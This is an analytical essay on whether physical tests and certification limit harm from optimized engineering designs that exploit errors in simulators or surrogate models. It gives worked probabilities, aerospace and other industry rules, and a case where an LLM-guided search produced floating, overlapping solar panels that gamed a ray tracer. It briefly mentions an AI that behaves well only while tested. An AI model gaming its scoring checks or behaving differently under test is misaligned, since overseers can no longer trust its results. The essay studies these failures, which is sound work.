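# Physical testing as a limit on harm from gamed engineering designs

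## How a design can score well and still be bad

In engineering design optimization, a computer program called an optimizer searches for the shape, material or layout that performs best at some task. An engineer expresses good performance as a number, such as the drag of a wing or the daily energy from a solar panel. The optimizer proposes candidate designs, a second program computes this number for each, and the optimizer keeps the best ones and varies them further. Some recent optimizers use a large language model to write and revise the code that generates each design.

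The optimizer maximizes a proxy, a computed score that stands in for the real performance the engineer wants. The score may come from a simulator, which uses physical equations to compute how a design would behave, or from a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a simulator or of test data. In *ShapeBench*, a set of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) report that one full flow simulation of a delta wing takes about 450 processor-hours, while the surrogate takes a tenth of a second on a graphics processor. An optimizer that has to score thousands of candidates therefore tends to use the surrogate, and engineers run the simulator only on the few that score highest.

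Every simulator and surrogate leaves something out or gets something wrong. A gamed design is one whose high score depends on such an error or omission. This can happen without intent, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep designs that score highly because of these flaws. How many gamed designs a search produces depends on optimization strength, meaning how many candidates it effectively considers and how well it exploits what it learns about the score.

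### From a computed score to a product in service

To design a metal bracket for an aircraft seat, engineers might first have an optimizer rank several thousand shapes by computed strength and weight. They then rerun the best few in a slower, more accurate simulator, choose one and make a prototype. In a qualification test, a laboratory loads, shakes or heats specimens to specified levels. If the bracket survives, the maker seeks certification, which is formal acceptance, by an authority or by the maker under law, that the product meets set requirements. The bracket enters service only after certification, and there it faces corrosion, careless use by passengers and years of vibration.

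A physical gate is a test on real hardware that a design must pass before release. What it can reveal depends on the test conditions, which are the loads, environment, duration and specimens the test covers. The false pass rate is the probability that a gamed design passes the gate. Even without gaming, hardware seldom behaves exactly as it did in simulation, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap. One study of robots built from simulated designs measures this gap as the share of simulated passes that fail when built. Some makers replace part of the physical testing with validated simulation (certification by analysis), and some sell or field a product in growing batches, releasing each only after the last has performed well (staged release).

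The argument that physical tests limit the harm from gaming holds only if gamed designs fail somewhere in this sequence. How likely they are to fail depends partly on how they arise.

### The optimizer's curse

An unbiased proxy can still overrate the design it selects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest tends to belong to an option that was overestimated by chance, so a decision maker who trusts that estimate should expect the option to turn out worse than estimated.

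*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Here, the pick is the option with the highest estimate, and the best is the option with the highest true value.

- The pick's estimate minus its own true value is at least as large as the pick's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option is worth more than the best.
- The pick's estimate minus the best option's true value is at least as large as the best option's estimate minus its own true value, because no option has a higher estimate than the pick.
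- The best option's estimate minus its own true value averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased.

It follows that the average overrating of the pick cannot be negative, and in practice it is positive whenever errors can change the ranking.

The overrating of the winning option grows with the number of options. In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces from Smith and Winkler, all options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the overrating, because the best option then wins more often on merit, but they reduce it less than the original paper stated. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced a column of figures after finding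 an error in their simulation model. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected overrating is 0.54 instead of 0.22.

An engineering search may cover far more than ten candidates of differing quality. Suppose true quality is normally distributed among designs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, and on average half of any high score is error. The expected values for the top-scoring design are as follows.

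| Designs scored | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overrating | Best true quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Stronger optimization increases overrating, but it increases true quality by the same amount. An engineer who scores a million designs instead of ten ends up with a better product, and the only drawback is that its score is twice as high as it should be. An engineer who knows the two distributions can correct this by halving the score. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this general kind. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions.

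Errors that all candidates share matter much less for gaming than errors that differ from design to design. A simulator that assumes ten per cent too much sunlight overrates every solar panel but leaves their ranking more or less intact.

### When a few errors are very large

The even split between real gain and error depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never occur. Extreme errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, so the most likely explanation for a very high score is one enormous error attached to a design of ordinary quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true quality of the selected candidates approaches the average of the whole pool as the score threshold rises without limit, and the gain in the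 table's third column disappears. If the error has a light tail, as a normal error does, and quality has no upper bound, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold. Kwa and colleagues wrote about the scores that developers use to train language models, but both theorems apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error.

A flaw in a simulator can have much the same effect. Suppose, in the setting of the table, that a flaw adds 10 points to the score of one design in 10,000, regardless of quality. A pool of 1,000 designs has about a 10% chance of containing a flawed one, and a pool of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. If the pool contains a flawed design, one almost certainly ranks first, and its true quality is close to the pool's average. Going from 1,000 designs to 10,000 therefore lowers the winner's expected quality from about 2.1 to about 1.1.

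*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how selective a search can safely be, based on whether score and quality still correlate among the top-scoring candidates. With normal errors, the correlation fades very slowly as selection tightens. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the distribution of quality, the correlation turns negative and further optimization does harm. The paper gives rough limits for a proxy that correlates with true quality at 0.99 across the whole pool. With thick-tailed errors, keeping less than the top 14% may be counterproductive, while the formula for normal errors allows selection down to about one design in fifty billion. A good overall correlation between simulator and reality is therefore not enough to show that a strong search is safe.

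These results mostly assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems not to hold in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case without that assumption, in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but has its heaviest tail among the worst designs. Maximizing the score then drives true quality down without limit. The case is artificial, but engineering models do tend to make their largest errors on strange designs.

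### Search beyond the region where the model is accurate

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish a "regressional" effect, in which selection favours noise, from an "extremal" effect, in which selection pushes towards extreme cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause of the extremal effect is an overly simple model, which may omit a term that is negligible over the observed range but important outside it. Another is a change of regime. For example, wind speed depends on height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than it does near the ground, so a formula that is correct below the boundary fails above it. These extrapolation errors are systematic, and a deterministic model will give the same wrong score however often an engineer reruns it.

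Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, describe how a design can score well and still be bad, using the example of on-chip inductors, the small metal coils in millimetre-wave radio and radar circuits. Designers typically train a surrogate model on layouts with known electromagnetic responses, then use an optimizer to search for a layout whose predicted response matches a target. The search converges on a layout with a predicted mismatch close to zero. When the designers run that layout through the full electromagnetic simulator, the mismatch is large, even though the surrogate was accurate on examples held out from training. Song and colleagues call this discrepancy the "optimization illusion".

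Good accuracy on held-out examples offers little protection here because those examples normally come from the same distribution as the training data, and the search has moved outside it. The problem is worst near the limits of achievable performance. Conventional sampling methods choose geometries without regard to performance, and the resulting performances cluster around common values, so the training set contains few of the exceptional devices the optimizer is searching for. The failure can also be hard to see. In one illustration, the predicted and simulated curves of the quality factor, a measure of how little energy the coil loses, have similar shapes, but their peaks are far enough apart that the design misses the target. Song and colleagues add training examples in the sparsely covered parts of the performance range, running an electromagnetic simulation for each.

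NeuralFoil is a neural network that approximates XFoil, a standard program for computing the flow around a wing section. Its mean error in drag can be as low as 0.37% in smooth, attached flow. But when Fazliani and colleagues searched for the design with the highest ratio of lift to drag, the two programs differed by about 9% on the best design found. They attribute the larger gap to the ratio, which amplifies errors, and to the network's unreliability at the edge of its high-confidence region.

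In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimized the wing section and flight path of a small glider for the shortest landing, again with NeuralFoil, which reports a confidence value with each prediction. To guard against extrapolation, their method normally rejects any wing for which confidence falls below 0.6 in the conditions the glider meets in flight. When they removed this rule as a test, the predicted landing score was 17% lower (160 against 192, where lower is better), but confidence fell to nearly zero and the winning wing section was physically impossible, with an upper surface that crossed its lower surface. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path, and the median error at the rest was 13%. With the rule in place, confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

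Sometimes no better simulator is available for comparison. When Fazliani and colleagues minimized the drag of a passenger car, every optimizer produced a shape with very low predicted drag and a rear that drooped implausibly towards the road. The surrogate's training data came from 12,000 flow simulations under a restricted commercial licence, and the benchmark cannot run new ones. Its diagnostic tools flagged the shapes as probable exploitation of the surrogate and suggested a minimum ground clearance at the rear.

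### Floating solar panels

Simulators that work directly from physical equations have gaps of their own. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, Google Research, May 2026) describes several that a search found while optimizing solar collectors that stand up from a roof. A flat panel in Boston captures only about a third of the available direct sunlight at seven in the morning on the summer solstice, because the light strikes it at a shallow angle. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues proposed three-dimensional arrangements that catch more of the low sun, including an "open cube" with solar cells on its floor and four walls.

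Brenner and colleagues first had a coding agent, Google's Antigravity, reproduce the 2012 calculations and correct several small errors in the original code. They then ran a tree search called Empirical Research Assistance, in which a language model is given a program that generates a structure, along with the structure's score, and writes a modified version. The score was the energy that the simulator computed for a single June day. Every six simulated minutes, the simulator traced a ray from each small patch of panel towards the sun, checked whether another panel blocked it, and added up the light absorbed, including one reflection.

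The first search returned structures about four times as efficient as the flat plate. Their panels floated near the top of the permitted volume, attached to nothing, where light could pass underneath. The simulator modelled optics but not structural support. Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a check that starts from the triangles touching the ground and moves outwards through shared corners. If the check cannot reach every panel, the structure receives a heavy penalty.

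The next search again produced high scores, this time from slivers less than a millimetre across and from panels stacked on top of one another. The ray tracer failed to register solid surfaces when the gaps between them were this small. Light passed through one panel to the next, so the simulator counted the same sunlight several times. The search also avoided shadows by placing parts of a structure outside the permitted volume. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlap and enforced the boundary.

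After these repairs the gains were modest. The best new structure with the same total panel area as the open cube, five times that of the flat panel, was an open-sided cavity with a central partition. It yielded 2,330.5 milliwatt-hours a day, 2.9% more than the cube's 2,265.3. Both yields are at most about 2.3 times the flat panel's, well short of the fourfold figure. A search that could use up to twenty times the flat panel's area did no better, because the crowded panels shaded one another. A more useful result may be a table-like structure that produced 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area.

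The coding agent and a human expert caught all of these exploits by inspecting the high-scoring structures for violations of physics, and they changed the code before the next search. Nobody built a prototype, and one was hardly needed to rule out the floating panels. The remaining 2.9% is harder to judge. It comes from a simulation of one midsummer day, with only direct sunlight and no electrical losses between cells. The simulator had already needed several repairs, and an error of a few per cent in it could account for the entire 2.9%.

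## The argument that physical tests turn gaming into wasted effort

A careful side-by-side trial outdoors would show whether the partitioned solar collector outperforms the open cube. If it did not, the builders would have lost some time and material, but no customer would have bought a worse product. The argument for relying on physical tests is that the same holds for engineering in general. A search may produce any number of gamed designs, but they fail on the test bench, so the harm from gaming is limited to wasted effort.

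No single text seems to set out the argument in full, though several describe the practice behind it. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, gives the example of car safety research. Companies crash test cars, which gives a "pretty good (not perfect)" indication of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers then try the cars where there is little traffic, which will probably reveal a fault such as a malfunctioning steering wheel. If a fault still gets through, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents, followed by a recall and a redesign, which is tested further. Karnofsky calls this an oversimplification, but he finds the same pattern in drug development, chemistry and software. He contrasts these fields with AI safety, where a system might behave well only while people are testing it.

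John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, makes the general argument that in most technical fields people try designs, see what goes wrong and repeat until something works. In the nearest engineering version, *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026) proposes having language models invent and evaluate thousands of chip architectures a week. He accepts the objection that such a search may optimize for the simulator's errors, and answers it with increasingly accurate checks, prototypes and measurements from chips in service.

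### Five premises

Reconstructed from these descriptions, the argument needs five premises. Anyone judging a particular product can check each of them separately.

| Premise | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A gamed design owes its score to a difference between the model and the world. | Measure how many designs that pass in simulation fail when built. |
| A physical test samples the world, so the difference shows up as a failure. | Compare the test conditions with the conditions of use, and calculate which failure rates the test can rule out. |
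| The maker releases nothing that has not passed. | List the tests that the design must pass before release. |
| A failed test does little damage. | Add up what failed tests cost. |
| The test's errors are independent of the model's errors. | Find out whether designers fit designs to a published test, and whether the optimizer learns from the tests or helps write them. |

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for robots, lists several ways that models can differ from the world, including wrong or missing physics, sensors that behave differently in simulation, and situations missing from training. A simulator may also define success wrongly and count episodes that would fail in reality as successes. A physical test brings in the real physics automatically, but it corrects a wrong definition of success only if the testers use a better one. For example, if a simulator counts a robot gripper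 as successful whenever an object leaves the table, testers who apply the same rule to a real gripper will pass one that crushes the objects it lifts.

The case for physical testing is still strong. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in his appendix to the official report on the Challenger space shuttle accident that "nature cannot be fooled" (Feynman, in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*). A workshop report, *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), calls field testing the "gold standard" for robots because faults still appear in the field after extensive simulation. According to the report, better physics and graphics engines narrow the gap between simulation and reality only within a limited domain.

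Any test still measures only some of a design's effects. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and would have done well in a laboratory. Its harm to people appeared only after decades of widespread use, and no engine test would have revealed it.

Some makers also skip physical testing. Sankaralingam thinks established kinds of digital logic often don't need hardware prototypes, because chip designers broadly accept detailed simulation as sufficient. Yet when he discusses hidden bugs, he relies on extensive prototyping with real workloads to catch them before manufacture. The argument from physical tests can support only the policy of building prototypes. Even then, the prototypes run on reconfigurable chips, which can reveal faulty logic but do not fully reproduce the heat or speed of the final chip.

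The damage from a failed test depends on the product. A bracket that snaps in a laboratory does little damage, while a drug that fails in a human trial may injure someone. Karnofsky describes drug testing as moving from the test tube to animals and then to people, a sequence that limits the damage from early failures.

### Why the errors must be independent

The forum post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* applies the idea of held-out examples to plans and goals. Passing a held-out check is good evidence because nobody optimized the plan to pass it. A physical test has this advantage if the optimizer has used only the simulator.

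Engineers can lose the advantage without noticing. Suppose a simulator leaves out a vibration that would crack an aircraft-seat bracket, and the engineers use the same simulator to decide which loads to test. The laboratory then also leaves out the vibration, so the bracket passes the test even though it would crack in use.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured shared errors in software that checks language models' answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding judges to a majority vote could make the accepted answers on this set less reliable, because it helped the wrong answers more than the right ones. The judges did not have this problem on a set of science questions. Hardware tests differ from language-model judges, but the same arithmetic applies to repeating them. If two tests each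 pass 1% of gamed designs, one in 10,000 will pass both when the tests are independent, but one in 100 will when both tests miss the same designs.

An imperfect second check can still help. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, studied genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that engineers arrange to perform logic inside a cell. A program can prove that a circuit computes the intended function, but ranking circuits by physical performance requires a simulator. Across 21,362 designs, Flynn measured how much performance is lost when a fast simulator chooses the circuit. The average loss was 0.305 on Flynn's scale when the fast simulator was used alone. It fell to 0.016 when about a third of the same budget went to re-scoring that simulator's top-ranked designs against a more trusted reference. Using only the reference gave a loss of 0.034, because the budget then covered fewer designs. Flynn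 chose the one-third split on the same data, so the benefit may be smaller on a new problem. Re-scoring is not a physical test, but it helps for the same reason, which is that the reference does not share all of the fast simulator's errors.

### The share of released designs that are gamed

To turn the premises into a calculation, let g be the gamed share of submitted designs, b the false pass rate, and a the rate at which good designs fail the test. For simplicity, every design that is not gamed counts as good.

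Take b = 1% and a = 5%, and suppose a maker submits 1,000 designs. If 100 of them are gamed, on average one of these passes, along with 855 of the 900 good designs. About 0.1% of the released designs are then gamed. If 900 of the 1,000 are gamed, nine of these pass along with 95 of the 100 good designs, and the share rises to about 8.7%. In general:

gamed share of released designs = gb / (gb + (1 − g)(1 − a))

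The table applies the formula with a = 5% throughout.

| Gamed share of submissions (g) | Gamed share of releases if b = 1% | Gamed share of releases if b = 10% | Tests per good design released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 8.7% | 49% | 10.5 |
| 99% | 51% | 91% | 105 |

The last column shows the wasted effort. Raising g from 10% to 90% makes each good release take nine times as many tests, as the argument predicts. But the gamed share of releases also rises, by a factor of about 74. The odds that a released design is gamed are b / (1 − a) times the odds before testing, or about 1/95 of them when b is 1%, whatever the value of g. If the search submits a pool with much worse odds, the odds among released designs worsen in the same proportion. The result is tolerable at 90% mainly because a 95-fold reduction is large.

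A false pass rate of 1% is strict compared with ordinary quality control. Inspectors who test a sample from a batch of goods traditionally accept a 5% risk of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality and a 10% risk of accepting one of the poorest tolerable quality, according to CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling* (2019), a training handout. These conventions apply to batches rather than designs, but if a test of designs had the same error rates, nearly half of the released designs would be gamed when g is 90%.

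Stronger optimization need not raise g if the model's errors have light tails. Designs that wrongly pass can also affect later searches. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that search for new knowledge, shows that if the false pass rate stays fixed, invalid finds can enter the accepted collection faster than genuine new ones. The collection can then influence what the system generates next. An engineering team that retrains its surrogate or optimizer on designs that passed would face the same problem.

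### One submission and a whole programme

The chance that a single submitted design is gamed and also passes is g times b, where g is the chance that the design is gamed and b is the chance that a gamed design passes. This product cannot exceed b, even if the search produces only gamed designs.

A development programme makes many submissions, and its total risk has no such bound. If a maker submits 100 gamed designs and each passes independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance reaches one half after 69 submissions, or after seven if each design passes with a probability of 10%.

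This calculation assumes that the designs pass or fail independently. If all 100 exploit the same flaw, and the test either always catches that flaw or always misses it, the chance of at least one pass stays at 1%, but if one passes, they all do. Most programmes probably fall between these two cases. When engineers repair the simulator after each failure, they push the search towards new flaws, as happened with the solar collectors, and this makes successive submissions more independent.

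A maker who stops at the first pass runs a smaller risk than one who releases everything that passes. Iyengar's exact formula for repeated attempts also covers this case. With g at 90%, b at 1% and a at 5%, a submission passes 10.4% of the time. After up to 20 submissions, there is an 89% chance that some design has passed and about an 8% chance that the maker has released a gamed one. Further attempts can raise the second figure no higher than 8.7%, and they cannot make the released design more trustworthy. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which concerns the training of language models on mathematics, derives the gamed share for a checker that never rejects a correct answer, and likewise finds that it does not formally depend on the number of attempts.

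However, problems differ in difficulty, and a long run of failures is a warning that the design that finally passes may be faulty. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked it against a more thorough set. They gave one point for a correct program and deducted between zero and eight points for a faulty one. When faulty programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free, and for some weak models it was zero. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be harder, and on harder tasks the program that finally passes is more likely to be faulty.

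The same effect can be large in engineering. Suppose half of a maker's design problems are easy for the optimizer, with g at 10%, and half are hard, with g at 99%, while b and a stay at 1% and 5%. A design that passes on the first attempt has about a 1.2% chance of being gamed. If three designs for a problem fail and the fourth passes, the problem is probably hard, and the fourth design has about a 45% chance of being gamed, even though its laboratory report could be identical to that of the design that passed on the first attempt.

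How a maker responds to failure therefore matters. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* warns that someone could keep reworking a goal until it passes the held-back check, which in effect trains on the check. A commenter on the post argues that the check is valuable as long as a failure leads to an institutional response, such as rethinking the approach from the start. In an engineering programme, this means treating a failed test as evidence about the simulator and the search as well as the individual design.

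The expense of physical testing does limit the number of submissions. In Sankaralingam's proposal, reasoning, analytical models and simulators cut 10,000 candidates a week to one or two that advance towards deployment. If each of these went to a physical test, the laboratory would receive only 52 to 104 designs a year out of about half a million candidates. However, 104 designs would be enough to reach the 63% in the example if all of them were gamed. The effect of such filters on g is uncertain. They remove designs that exploit an error in only one of the models, but designs that exploit an error common to all of them may survive.

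### Raising g and raising b

So far b has stayed fixed while the search became stronger. Raising g sends more gamed designs to an equally strict test, whereas raising b makes each gamed design more likely to pass, which weakens the bound on every submission. With g at 90%, raising b from 1% to 50% increases the gamed share of releases from 8.7% to 83%.

The two changes also look different to the maker. A rise in g causes more failed tests, which the maker will notice because they cost money. A rise in b from 1% to 50% in this example raises the overall pass rate from about 10% to 55%, so anyone who measures gaming by the number of failed tests would conclude that the optimizer had improved.

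Software provides some evidence that stronger generators can raise b. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that wrong answers passed the tests more often when they came from more capable models. For checkers that give a numerical score, he traces the effect to where the acceptance threshold is set, so resetting the threshold may correct part of the effect. Physical tests may be harder to pass by accident, but an optimizer that learns from their results or helps write them could similarly raise b.

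People can raise the false pass rate, b, without an optimizer. Feynman found that certification criteria in the shuttle programme gradually became less strict. He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. An estimate of b based on judgement could be just as uncertain, and when the gamed share of releases is small, that share rises almost in proportion to b.

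Physical tests therefore limit the harm from stronger optimization only if the optimization raises only the share of submitted designs that are gamed (g), the number of submissions stays modest, and the chance that a gamed design passes (b) stays fixed at a low value. Even then, g must not come too close to 100%. If g is 99% and b is 1%, about as many gamed designs as good ones pass the test.

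## Listing the tests a design must pass before release

A false pass rate is meaningful only if somebody runs the test and acts on the result, and the calculations above assumed both. An assessor can check this for a real product by listing every physical test between design and delivery to the customer. Each entry should record who runs the test, on what specimen, under what conditions, and whether failure blocks release.

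One test to list is the strength test of an airliner's wing. In an example Button gave in *Aerospace America* in about 2022, a wing must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity, and a safety margin raises that figure to 3.75. The maker puts an aircraft in a rig and pulls the wings up with cables to that load and beyond, until they snap. Most of this test's entry in the list is easy to fill in, but two parts need care.

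A design can pass a physical test and still fail in use if the test conditions are wrong. In a wing test, cables apply loads that engineers have calculated, so a wing can pass and still break in flight if the calculation was wrong. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.301 Loads* therefore requires makers to validate their methods for calculating loads with measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. The US rule for large helicopters, eCFR's *§ 29.307 Proof of structure*, also requires makers to account for the environment in which the structure will operate.

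*Proof of Structure* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, asks them to investigate any failure below the required load. The investigation may lead to a redesign, a corrected analysis or another test. Whether the maker has to test again depends on how well it understands the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis. Such a failure therefore delays approval, but the design that enters service may not have passed the same test.

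Recording who chose the tests also helps. According to EASA's *Additional information and links* (2026), the applicant proposes how it will show compliance, and EASA decides whether to accept the proposal. Garcia (2026), in *Aeroelastic certification with EASA*, estimates that the maker of a large aeroplane may produce about 1,500 certification documents. EASA may review 40–70% of them, depending on the novelty and complexity of the design and on the maker's past performance.

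### How the tests differ between industries

Official rules require a test on real hardware for some products but not for others.

| Product | Who accepts the design | Physical evidence before release | How a design can avoid a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft structure | Aviation authority | Strength tests for new structure, alongside analysis | It closely resembles a structure that passed earlier tests |
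| Cars in the United States | The maker | Whatever the maker needs to certify the car with reasonable care | The maker relies on simulation or engineering judgement |
| Cars in the European Union | National approval authority | Tests on vehicles that represent the type | Simulation replaces the test, for certain listed requirements |
| US medical devices cleared by similarity | Food and Drug Administration | Often laboratory tests, seldom a clinical trial | Data on an earlier device cover the point |
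| Buildings | Local building authority | Tests of materials and some components | Nobody normally tests the whole structure |
| Software updates to approved products | Often the maker, within agreed limits | Varies, and may be a test of the software alone | The maker judges that the update does not affect the approval |

Aircraft structure comes close to what the argument assumes, but even there physical tests supply only part of the evidence. An aircraft must carry its limit load, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation, and its ultimate load, normally 1.5 times as high, without failing. The FAA considers it impractical in most cases to show this by tests alone. An ultimate-load test often bends the specimen permanently, so the number of specimens limits how many loading conditions the maker can test, and the maker uses analysis for the rest.

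How much testing the FAA expects depends on how closely the design resembles an older one. New structure, with significantly different geometry, load paths or materials, typically needs new strength tests. A design comparable to one already tested may need only limited additional testing, and a near copy may need none beyond the old tests. As an example of a near copy, the FAA describes a heavier version of an aircraft with thicker parts and larger fasteners but generally the same materials and layout. The revised analysis for that version could be reliable without further tests.

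An optimized bracket could fall at either end of this scale. If a program generated it from scratch, with branching struts unlike anything the maker has built, it would probably count as new structure and need a test. If the program slightly thinned every wall of a conventional bracket, the maker might classify it as a near copy. The bracket could then enter service without its own strength test, although the maker would have to justify the classification.

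Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards describe the tests that the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, uses to check cars, but makers don't have to run those tests. The law forbids a maker to certify a car if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know the certificate is false or misleading. The regulator buys some models after they go on sale, tests them and can order a recall. Makers still crash many prototypes, but an assessor has to ask the maker which of those tests could have stopped the launch.

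In the European Union, a maker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car. Independent technical services run or witness the tests. For certain requirements, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows simulation instead if the maker has validated the computer model against physical tests.

Many moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This means that both have the same intended use and any difference in technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA often asks for laboratory data on properties such as strength or electrical safety, but seldom for a clinical trial. The earlier device may have reached the market by comparison with a still earlier one. After several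 such steps, a new device can be quite unlike the last one tested in patients.

Buildings are the weakest case for the argument, because most are one-offs and the first full-size specimen is the building itself. An engineer calculates the strength, a local authority reviews the plans, laboratories crush samples of the concrete, and inspectors check that the builders follow the drawings. These checks can catch bad concrete or careless work, but a gamed layout built from good concrete would pass. The International Building Code, a model code that many US jurisdictions adopt, provides for a load test of a completed building when there is reasonable doubt about its strength. But there may be no reason for doubt if the only evidence about the layout comes from the model that made it look strong.

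### Certification by analysis

Some aircraft makers want simulation to replace more of the remaining physical tests. Under certification by analysis, the regulator judges the evidence for a particular design and does not approve the program that produced the evidence. Patrick Safarian, an FAA specialist, said in a talk reported in Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE* (2018) that the agency has no list of approved analysis tools. The maker has to show that its model is accurate enough, or errs on the safe side.

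EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum on aircraft structures, describes the procedure. Engineers start by verifying the model, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. They then validate it by comparing its predictions with measurements. Deformations should usually agree within 5%, and stresses and strains within 10%, though EASA does not treat these limits as hard rules. (Strain is the proportion by which a material stretches or shortens under load.)

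If the model's predictions agree poorly with the test results, engineers may calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters. EASA warns against adjusting them blindly until the numbers match, because the calibrated model may be valid only for that set of test data.

Engineers also have to establish where the model applies. The validation domain is the range of designs and conditions for which tests support the model, and the application domain is the range in which the maker wants to use it. The maker can rely on the model if the application domain lies inside the validation domain, but needs new tests if it lies well outside, as when a maker uses a model of bird strikes on metal for a composite part. EASA considers partial overlap the hardest case, because engineers must judge whether the new design is similar enough to the old one. One option it mentions is to run additional tests if the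 computed strain exceeds a threshold, such as 80% of the maximum allowable value.

Safarian described an extrapolation of this kind for Boeing's composite fuselage. The FAA's crash specification called for an impact at 30 feet per second, but Boeing's test facility could not lift the fuselage high enough to reach that speed. Boeing dropped it at 22 feet per second and showed that the results matched its simulation. Since energy rises with the square of speed, the specified impact has about 86% more energy than the tested one, and the evidence for how the fuselage would behave at that higher energy came from the simulation.

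One argument for relying on such models is that they save money and time. Anthony Waas, an engineer at the University of Michigan who helps develop simulation methods, writes that a physical test can cost 100 times as much as a virtual one. Preparing a physical test may take several months, while a simulation takes hours on a powerful computer.

Safety is another reason. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a certification test flight in New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two engineers on board. The crew was practising a take-off with one engine at idle, and the maker wanted a low take-off speed so that the jet could use shorter runways. Button recounts that US investigators concluded a simulation could have shown beforehand that the target speed was unattainable. The physical test did expose the error, but the harm went far beyond wasted effort.

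Simulation can also cover conditions that flight tests cannot explore in practice. Electric aircraft that take off vertically have several rotors under computer control. According to an EASA research project description, the combinations of configuration, flight regime, rotor speed and possible failure are too numerous to explore by flight testing. Even for conventional aircraft, simulation and testing can each cover what the other misses. *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification* (Hallez, Yadabettu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two to check for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing. The paper demonstrates the method with vibration measurements on a full-size F-16 fighter.

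Simulations are still inaccurate in some of the conditions that matter most. Button reports that they cannot yet accurately predict a wing's maximum lift close to a stall, where the air separates from the wing's surface. The usual method and a more detailed one can differ by 10–15% on this figure. Waas, who supports virtual testing, acknowledges that current tools cannot accurately model how carbon-fibre structures fail when loads exceed the design limits.

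Regulators have moved slowly. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, revised in December 2025, listed the 2020 proposal as still under review following public comments. In an undated conference abstract, Melanie Herman and Willem Doeland of EASA want to begin the discussion of reduced testing with structures similar to existing ones and leave new structures until later (Herman and Doeland, in *Reliability of Composite Analysis*). The German aerospace centre DLR compared a virtual assessment of Airbus A320 flaps with existing test results and found that the approach worked, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026), but it was still trying to win broad acceptance for the approach in June 2026.

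Progress is faster for vertical take-off aircraft. In September 2026 the standards body EUROCAE published *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*. Under this guidance, sessions with a pilot in a flight simulator can partly or fully replace flight tests for showing that an aircraft handles acceptably. The guidance is an industry standard intended to support EASA's requirements, so an assessor still needs to check what EASA has accepted for the particular aircraft.

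### When the optimizer searched on the same model

Certification by analysis creates a problem for the argument's fifth premise, that the errors of the test and the model are independent. If an optimizer has found a design that scores well because of an error in a simulator, the design will also score well when the same simulator is used to produce compliance evidence.

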